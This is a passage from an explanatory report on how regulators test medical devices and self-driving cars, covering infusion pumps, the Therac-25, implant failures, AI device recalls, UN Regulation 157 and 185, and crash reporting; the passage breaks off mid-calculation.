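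Manufacturers also choose the pass mark. In the French study, *Accuracy of low-weight versus standard syringe infusion pump devices depending on altitude*, one company's limit was 3 per cent and the other's was 4. *Accuracy of infusion flow rates and bolus doses for portable infusion pump* reports that Japan's government standards instead set a single limit of 20 per cent for simple pumps that work by squeezing a balloon. A fixed limit is easier to enforce, but it has to be loose enough for a whole category of products.

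For the Plum pumps, comparison with earlier models worked well. At very low flow rates, the Plum 360 could be off by 10 per cent and the Plum Duo by 5 per cent. The Plum Solo, which the FDA cleared in April 2025 by comparison with the Duo, has an error limit of 3 per cent under standard conditions and 5 per cent under harder ones, according to Innolitics' *Plum Solo™ Precision IV Pump*, a copy of the FDA's file. ICU Medical also advertises 3 per cent for the "Precision" version of the Duo, but cites the older IEC test, so the two figures may not be comparable.

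### The evidence ICU Medical filed

A pump can pass the flow test and still kill a patient if a nurse types 50 instead of 5. The FDA therefore asks pump manufacturers for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the pump adequately controls over-delivery", and supports it with narrower claims about each cause of over-delivery. The flow test supports the claim about the mechanism, a test of the valve supports the claim about gravity, and trials in which nurses program the pump support the claim about typing errors.

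ICU Medical argued in its safety case for the Duo that it had identified and addressed the hazards, that the design was reliable, and that the design requirements were adequate and tested. It submitted results for flow accuracy, uncontrolled flow and air in the line, among others, but no clinical trial. The FDA had considered asking for clinical studies more often, but The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) noted that the final version of the guidance appeared to soften that expectation.

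The public summary lists the tests but few of the results, so an outsider can buy a pump and repeat the flow test but cannot check the whole argument. Clearance also does not prevent later faults. Baxter filed a new application for its Spectrum IQ pump to cover software and labelling changes related to two recalls, according to Innolitics' *Spectrum IQ Infusion System with Dose IQ Safety Software (3570009)*. Recall counts alone cannot show whether the 2014 guidance made pumps safer, because they also depend on how many pumps hospitals use and how carefully people look for faults.

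### The Therac-25 and the software standard

Software is harder to test than a pump's flow because a fault may appear only after an unusual sequence of events. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated cancer patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had mechanical or electrical locks to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL relied mainly on software.

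Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died from their injuries. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction. The patient received roughly 100 times the prescribed dose. AECL could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's staff worked out that it appeared only when the operator typed quickly.

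A different fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a check that the machine was in the right position. In both cases, a lock separate from the software could have stopped the beam. When AECL carried out a formal safety analysis in 1983, it left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no apparent justification.

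IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software published in 2006, is much more cautious. It requires a company to assume that its software will fail when working out how dangerous the software could be. The company then assigns the software to Class A if a failure could not injure anyone, Class B if it could cause a minor injury, and Class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. A hardware lock that makes the failure harmless can put the software in a lower class, which gives companies a reason to include the kind of safeguard that AECL removed.

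A higher class requires more work. For Class C, the company must write down requirements, design the software in detail, test its parts separately and together, and trace each safeguard to a test. It must also keep track of software from other suppliers and investigate faults after release. These process requirements don't limit the number of bugs or guarantee that a tester will type as fast as the operator in Tyler. The public evidence can also be limited. Innolitics found that the summary for an update to another pump's software cited IEC 62304 and reported that tests had met the acceptance criteria, but largely omitted the criteria themselves.

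### Cybersecurity, from advice to statute

The maker of a networked pump has to consider deliberate attacks as well as the accidents that AECL had to worry about. The FDA first published guidance on building security into new devices in October 2014. The guidance, which was not binding, advised companies to consider threats during design and to document their safeguards. In July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could take control of it and change a patient's dose. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way.

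Congress made security a legal requirement in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main device law. It took effect in March 2023 and covers new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The company must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and release updates, with urgent ones for critical flaws;
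- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other components in the device.

Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to reject an application at the outset if this material is missing. That consequence is stronger than any under the old guidance, and it comes before anyone has been hurt. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, the manufacturer can also easily use the bill of materials to look up which of its devices contain that component.

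But "reasonable assurance" is also an open-ended duty, and the FDA still relies on guidance to explain what is enough. It expanded that guidance in 2023 and updated it in 2025. The public summary for the Plum Solo, cleared two years after section 524B took effect, says only that testing "confirmed the system is effective in addressing cybersecurity threats", and it cites the 2014 guidance, which the FDA had already replaced. The FDA saw more than the public did, but other companies cannot tell from the summary how much testing was enough. The law also does little about old equipment, because a pump already in a hospital needs no new application unless its manufacturer changes it significantly.

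### Updating an AI device within agreed limits

Security updates usually don't change a device's medical function, but retraining an AI device on new data can. Retraining may improve the device, but it can also make it worse, for example for patients who were rare in the new data. Under the ordinary rules, a company needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needed a new review, companies might leave outdated software in use.

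In the same December 2022 law, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what the risks are. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

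Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company may retrain the program on images from new models of scanner.
2. It tests the new version on 1,000 scans that it has kept out of the training data.
3. The new version must find at least 92 per cent of bleeds and raise a false alarm on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans, with separate results for older and younger patients.
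4. If it passes, the company releases it and tells hospitals what has changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

Using the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

The company and the regulator agree on the pass mark before either knows the result, which is rare among the examples so far. The weak point is the test data. If a company tries 20 versions that should all fail, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. A good plan therefore limits how often the company can reuse the same test scans. The scans must also resemble those of real patients. Researchers warn that a device validated in one country may perform less well in another (RAPS, 2025).

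The table puts the five questions to four of these tests.

| Question | Pump flow test | IEC 62304 | Section 524B | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Yes, for inaccurate flow, but not for typing errors | Indirectly, through how the company writes software | Partly | Yes, if the test data resemble real patients |
| Is there a pass mark in advance? | Yes, chosen by the company | For the steps, not for the number of faults | Only "reasonable assurance" | Yes, agreed with the FDA |
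| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Yes, with a pump and a balance | Only with the company's records | Partly, with the list of components | Only with the test data |
| Does failure have a consequence? | No clearance, or a recall | No clearance, or a recall | The FDA can reject the application | The company cannot release the update |
| Does anyone revise it? | Yes, but slowly | Slowly; amended in 2015 | The FDA revises its guidance | The company can propose a new plan |

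### Hips cleared by comparison

Comparison with earlier devices is much riskier for a hip implant, which may take years to fail inside a patient, than for a pump, whose accuracy can be measured on a test bench in a day. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant from the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial first. The implant had a metal ball that moved in a metal socket. As the metal parts rubbed together, they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation.

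In 2007, Australia's national joint registry, which tracks how long implants last, reported an unusually high failure rate for DePuy's ASR hip implants. DePuy recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. British registry data showed that about 13 per cent of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years.

In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ASR XL's predicates and found a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades. It included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed. Each company had compared its device with earlier ones, but nobody had to show that the ASR XL's combination of features worked in patients. Small differences can add up over such a chain, and a predicate's later failure does not automatically disqualify later devices that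 relied on it.

Metal-on-metal hips were officially in Class III, the highest-risk class. The 1976 law let certain older types of device, and new ones like them, use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. The FDA did not do so for these hips until 2016, almost six years after the DePuy recall.

### Breast implants that passed an audit

The European failure had a different cause. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and repeatedly inspected the company. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The inspectors examined documents and procedures, and the rules did not require them to test the implants.

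French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, perhaps 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British government review estimated that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The Medical Device Regulation now requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, and the auditors must test a sample of devices.

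Public regulators are not always more careful than private ones. FDA inspectors found serious problems at PIP's factory in 2000, when they visited to look at a different kind of implant, but the FDA also cleared the DePuy hip. The European auditors checked a process and not the product, while the FDA compared the product with earlier ones without asking for evidence from patients.

### Recalled AI devices

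The same gap has appeared in medical AI. Nearly all AI devices on the American market came through the 510(k) route, and many had never been tested in a trial with patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 of these devices with the FDA's recall database and classified each by whether its public FDA summary reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a trial that followed new patients.

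Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had at least one recall. They had 182 recalls between them, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

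This is a reason for more clinical testing, but it does not show that a trial would have prevented the recalls. Companies may have run studies that the public summaries left out. The count of 182 also overstates the number of separate problems, because a fault that affected several devices was counted once for each device. Twenty-seven of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a trial of the AI's accuracy might not have revealed.

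Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to rush launches. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, so more users are likely to notice a fault. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but did not identify an error.

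The researchers propose requiring trials with new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies more evidence. The FDA has so far relied on advice. It issued draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025 and later asked for comments on how to measure their performance in real use. Even a device that performs as described may not help patients. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical summit's warning that clearance doesn't necessarily require evidence of better clinical outcomes. It adds that some companies probably avoid FDA review altogether by describing their mental-health chatbots as wellness products.

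### When approval blocks a lawsuit

Patients can sometimes sue over faults that regulators missed. The 1976 law bars states from setting requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury that finds a design negligent in effect requires the manufacturer to use a different one, so companies argued that the law blocked such cases.

Whether "safe and effective" becomes a test for a device depends on how the device reached the market. Lora Lohr, the patient in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after a wire in her pacemaker failed. Medtronic had brought the pacemaker to market through the 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let Lohr sue because the FDA had only compared the device with earlier ones and had not required any particular design.

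*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, and Medtronic could not change the design without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that approval set federal requirements for that specific device, so a jury could not add to them. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules, but they may struggle to find evidence of a violation before a court dismisses the case.

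Justice Antonin Scalia argued for the majority that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped, while the FDA considers both groups. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients and probably had not meant to take away their right to compensation.

Together, the rulings give companies a reason to seek full approval, because it is a strong safe harbour. They also let patients sue over the devices that the FDA has reviewed least closely. In 2013, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle roughly 8,000 American claims over the ASR hip. Those claims might have failed if the hip had had full approval. Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* that a court can decide a whole industry has fallen behind, but under *Riegel* a court generally cannot do that for a fully approved device, even if new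 evidence shows that the design is worse than an alternative. The manufacturer must still report injuries to the FDA, but it faces less risk of patient lawsuits if it is slow to improve the design.

This protection is harder to defend because full approval doesn't always involve a thorough test. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, as a modification of an older approved product, without requiring a new clinical trial. The wires were prone to fracture, which could cause painful, unnecessary shocks or stop the defibrillator from delivering a needed one. Medtronic withdrew the product in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. In January 2009 a federal judge cited *Riegel* and dismissed the patients' claims.

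## How do you test whether a car drives like a careful and competent human?

A device maker can test a new infusion pump against an older one on a bench, but the legal benchmark for a self-driving car is a human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The Act does not explain how to measure either. United Nations vehicle rules also refer to a "competent and careful human driver".

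British juries have long applied almost the same phrase to human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a motorist is guilty of dangerous driving if their driving falls far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The jury hears what one person did on one occasion, and most jurors can draw on their own driving experience. But an official who approves a self-driving car has to judge in advance how its software will drive, possibly in thousands of cars and in situations nobody has yet described.

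The "careful and competent" standard sets a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But it leaves open whether officials should compare crash totals or judge each situation separately. Suppose careful drivers cause ten serious crashes per 100 million miles and a driverless car causes four, but in two of those four the car drove into a trench that any careful human would have seen. The car is safer overall but was careless twice, so whether it passes depends on which method officials use.

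### A formula for one manoeuvre

The most precise answer so far, UN Regulation 157, covers only automated lane keeping. The car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane, and the person behind the wheel must be ready to take over on request. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, applied only up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice that meant motorway traffic jams. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021.

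*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), starts with an open-ended requirement that the car not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It then sets numerical limits for several situations. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. Its sensors must reach at least 46 metres ahead, and a government-appointed laboratory checks the range the manufacturer declares.

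The most detailed rule deals with a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid a collision if three conditions hold:

1. The other car keeps a constant speed.
2. Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking.
3. At the moment when the tyre reaches that point, the time to collision (TTC) is long enough.

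TTC is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The regulation defines "long enough" as

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. The formula follows from school physics. During the delay the automated car closes 0.35 × v metres. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes v² / (2 × 6) metres to bring the closing speed to zero. Dividing the total distance by v gives the formula.

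If an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 24 km/h, the closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The limit is then 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, so the automated car must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 11.8 metres when the other car's tyre reaches the reference point.

For situations outside these formulas, such as a car that brakes while cutting in, the manufacturer has to show that its system limits the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human. An appendix describes that human with a few numbers, several of them from Japanese research:

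- The driver notices the other car once it has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
- Judging that the car is cutting in takes 0.4 seconds.
- Starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
- The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car by about 7.6 m/s².

At the same closing speed of 10 metres per second, this driver covers 11.5 metres of the gap before braking begins, about 5.5 while the braking force builds, and about 4 at full force. The driver therefore needs 21 metres in all, counted from the first noticeable drift. If that drift began 0.72 seconds before the tyre reached the reference point, the gap shrank by 7.2 metres in that time, so the driver needs 13.8 metres when the tyre reaches the point. The table compares the two yardsticks.

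| Gap at the reference point | Time to collision | Does the formula require the car to avoid a crash? | Would the model driver avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | 1.5 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 13 metres | 1.3 seconds | Yes | No |
| 10 metres | 1.0 second | No | No |

The formula is slightly stricter than the model driver in this example, mainly because it assumes a faster reaction. At 10 metres, a car that reacted and braked as the formula assumes would still hit the other car, at about 17 km/h instead of 36. That crash would not breach the cut-in rule, but the general duty to avoid any collision the car can safely avoid would still apply.

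This lets a laboratory test whether a car is "competent and careful" on a track with a dummy car. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation now contains two driver models. They cover three kinds of motorway event and separate the crashes that an automated car should prevent from those it cannot. In the newer model, the driver can also slow gently before the danger becomes acute, as good drivers often do.

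### Why no formula covers city driving

In 2022, countries extended Regulation 157 to lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. As the regulation covered more driving tasks, its text became less precise in places. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to be "free of unreasonable risks" and to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, but an engineer cannot put either phrase into a braking formula.

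The problem is much harder on city streets. On a motorway, a cut-in depends mainly on the speeds of two vehicles, the gap between them and the timing of the sideways movement. At a city junction, the right action may depend on a dozen features, including a cyclist's speed, a parked van, the phase of the traffic light, rain, and whether a child is looking at the road. Even with only five possible values each, twelve features would give about 244 million combinations. A computer could simulate them all, but someone would first have to decide what a careful driver does in each, and experienced drivers would often disagree.

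The human model in Regulation 157 also does nothing but brake, while a good city driver may edge forward to be seen, wave a pedestrian across, or cross a painted line to pass a stopped lorry. The cut-in formula assumes that the car has already recognised the vehicle ahead, but in a city, recognising what is there can be the hardest part of the task.

Even basic definitions are difficult to settle. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users" in the new UN rules. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a car may encounter, but some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to the meeting record in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The delegates postponed the question.

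### What the industry standards add

Car engineers already had consensus standards for parts of the problem. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering computer that fails. The company scores each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how hard it would be for the driver to regain control. The scores determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. Sudden loss of steering at motorway speed gets the top score on all three scales, so it is level D. For that level, the standard's usual target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

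The scale for control is based on having a driver. In a car without one, nobody can correct a fault, so engineers have to give many hazards the worst score.

A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. A camera may mistake a photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist and make the car brake hard in fast traffic. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. It divides situations by whether the company knows about them and whether they are dangerous. The company redesigns the system or restricts where it operates to deal with known dangers. It looks for unknown ones with road tests and simulations, though these cannot prove that none remain. The standard calls for acceptance criteria but leaves the company to set them, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices.

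UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories), covers the whole product. It requires a safety case like the one the FDA asks infusion-pump makers to provide. For a driverless taxi, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe in one city, with narrower claims about pedestrians, roadworks, sensor failures, maintenance and the staff who help cars remotely. The standard includes long lists of things a company might forget and common mistakes in reasoning, and it calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test.

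Work under ISO 26262 can support the claims about faults, and work under ISO 21448 can support the claims about misjudged situations. But completing the documents these standards require does not show that the whole car is safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that collecting such documents used to be an accepted way to justify releasing a driver-assistance system, but is no longer sufficient for automated driving.

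### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, at least under specified conditions. The rules come in two versions with largely the same text, one for each of two international agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. It binds the countries that apply it, and an approval in one counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to adopt.

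Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Most of the detail concerns what a manufacturer has to do and prove. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of the global version, from which the following steps come:

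1. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the car may drive itself, including the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and traffic.
2. It runs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design to the last car on the road. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check the system periodically.
3. It tests the car in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads.
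4. It shows that its simulator is credible and explains the simulator's limits.
5. It combines the results in a safety case, which must show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.
6. The authority examines the evidence and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.
7. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer monitors them, investigates dangerous events, reports them to the authorities and updates its list of hazards. A recorder in each car stores the relevant data.

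Each kind of testing makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a scene in which a child steps out from behind a van, each with a slightly different speed and distance, but it may get the physics or the child's behaviour wrong. A track test uses a real car, but only in situations that someone has thought to stage. Driving on real roads exposes the car to situations nobody planned for, but the most dangerous ones rarely occur.

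The check on simulators matters because simulation can supply most of the evidence. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop on a wet track and the simulator predicts 26. Any claim about wet roads that relies on the simulator is then too optimistic, and the manufacturer has to correct the model or find other evidence.

The draft's driving requirements are broad. For example, the car "shall not cause a collision" and must try to make an unavoidable one less severe. Sidley notes that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The drafters left these out deliberately. According to the March 2026 meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

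The negotiators treated the human benchmark the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which each manufacturer explains how it has applied "competent and careful", taking national differences into account. A manufacturer may compare its car with a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, describe careful behaviour and show that the car behaves that way, or combine methods. The guidance would not favour any of these methods. A manufacturer could therefore choose the method that suits its car, provided that the authority accepts its explanation.

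Other guidance drafted in spring 2026 leaves much to judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), one proposal would have manufacturers assess how well their tests cover environments, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, but states that none of these alone is a robust measure. Another, on testing how the car responds when it can no longer continue normally, removed references to statistical methods for choosing the number of participants. The guidance cannot create new obligations, and countries will not vote on it before March 2027.

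### Arguing backwards from the conclusion

There are strong reasons to use a safety case rather than a fixed test. A test that suits a Tokyo taxi might be useless for a lorry on a German motorway, and would soon be out of date. Manufacturers can also design cars to pass a test they know in advance. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect the official emissions test and cut their pollution only while it was running. In a safety case, the company must state why it believes the car is safe, so an outsider can look for the claim with the weakest support.

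But the company writes the case after deciding it wants to sell the car. Nancy Leveson, who had helped reconstruct the Therac-25 accidents, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that safety analysts should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of the danger is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved and missed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. An outside adviser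 had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised a similar concern about the UN draft. It supported requiring both safety management and a safety case, but told the US government that without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also asked for objective criteria for comparing the car with a human driver. The Nimrod case suggests that an outside reviewer also has to look for what the company has missed.

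The UN rules help here by letting the authority run its own "confirmatory" tests. Under the draft guidance, the assessor may choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the car for. The choice of scenarios can greatly change the result. If a car fails 2 per cent of realistic scenarios, its manufacturer can still report a perfect score by including only scenarios the car has already passed. But if an assessor picks 200 realistic scenarios at random, the chance that the car passes them all is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. The rules don't fix how many confirmatory tests an authority must run, however, and an authority with few engineers may run only a handful.

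Manufacturers could also write the safety argument earlier. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* proposes developing it alongside the car and revising it as the design changes. Manufacturers can then respond to a gap in the evidence by adding a sensor or lowering the speed limit, whereas a company that finds the gap a month before launch will be tempted to explain it away.

Reports from cars on the road are harder to dispute. Consumer Reports describes three tiers in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones, and periodic reports on trends. It also wants companies to report miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them. The reports can also cover near misses. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists, the European Commission examined 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in a large American driving study. The distance to the vehicle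 ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Regulators might one day set a pass mark for a measure like this and apply it without waiting for injuries. For now, reporting can reveal a bad safety case only after the car is on the road with the public.

It will be hard to make a safety case for cars with "end-to-end" designs, in which a single AI model turns camera images directly into driving decisions. Japan told the negotiators in October 2026 that the reasons for such a model's decisions are hard to see, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end system also has few separate parts to make claims about in a safety case. The same difficulty arises in safety cases for other AI models.

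The table applies the report's five questions to the precise rule and the two broader approaches.

| Question | Regulation 157, cut-in rule | UL 4600 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Yes, to one kind of crash | Yes in aim; it depends on the company's argument | Yes in aim; it depends on the company's argument |
| Is there a pass mark in advance? | Yes, a formula | The company sets its own | Only "unreasonable risk" and the human benchmark |
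| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Yes, on a track | Only with the company's evidence | The authority can run its own tests; the public cannot check the whole case |
| Does failure have a consequence? | No approval | None, unless a law or contract requires it | No approval, once the regulation is in force |
| Does anyone revise it? | Yes; countries extended the regulation in 2022 | Yes, in new editions | Yes; negotiators plan final drafts of the next changes by January 2029 |

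### What the United States and Britain will do with the rules

American officials helped to write the UN rules and praised the result, but the approach does not fit American law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually steps in when it finds a defect or a breach of a standard. Federal law also requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A duty to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable is neither specific nor objective, and Sidley concludes that the United States will "almost certainly" not copy the UN text into its regulations.

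The United States still has to respond to the global regulation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a global regulation, and to explain in writing if it decides that it can't. So far NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it asked for comments on new guidance that could include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and the comment period runs until July 2027. An American company may therefore write a safety case to sell cars in Europe or Japan without having to show one to its own federal regulator. China may go further than the UN text, since its delegate said in January that it was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

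Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 should apply there unless the government opts out. British officials have supported the rules, but in September 2026 they submitted a paper listing requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement. Where the instructions are missing, assessors must enforce a requirement without an agreed way to test it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the competent and careful driver is on the agenda again for the drafting group's meeting in The Hague on 7 December.

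Even with a UN approval, a self-driving car will need a separate authorisation under the 2024 Act before it can be used on British roads. This authorisation names a company responsible for how the car drives. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Much of a safety case written for Regulation 185 could probably be reused in Britain, since the human benchmark is nearly the same. The Act's other aim, safer roads overall, is harder to demonstrate with one company's evidence. It also depends on how many self-driving cars there are and whether they replace careful drivers or drunk ones.

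## What have crashes, lawsuits and insurance claims shown about driverless cars?

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer argues in advance that its car will be safe. Once the car is in use, crash records can show whether the argument was right. Failures are much easier to detect here than in cybersecurity, where a company may never notice a break-in. A crash leaves damage and witnesses, and often a police report and an insurance claim. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, so researchers know a good deal about how often human drivers crash and how.

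### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) made crash reporting compulsory for automated cars. It covers systems that do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. The agency served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). They had to report a qualifying crash within one day of hearing about it and send an update within ten days. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that even unverified information triggered the duty, so companies could not wait to finish their own investigations.

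NHTSA has since relaxed some of the requirements. In 2023 it added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). In June 2025 it stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The 2025 form also dropped the crash's zip code, a field that helps researchers compare crashes with local human driving, but NHTSA restored it in September.

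The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, publishes its mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

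### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started with the easiest case, in which the cars never kill anyone:

1. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109.
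2. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ.
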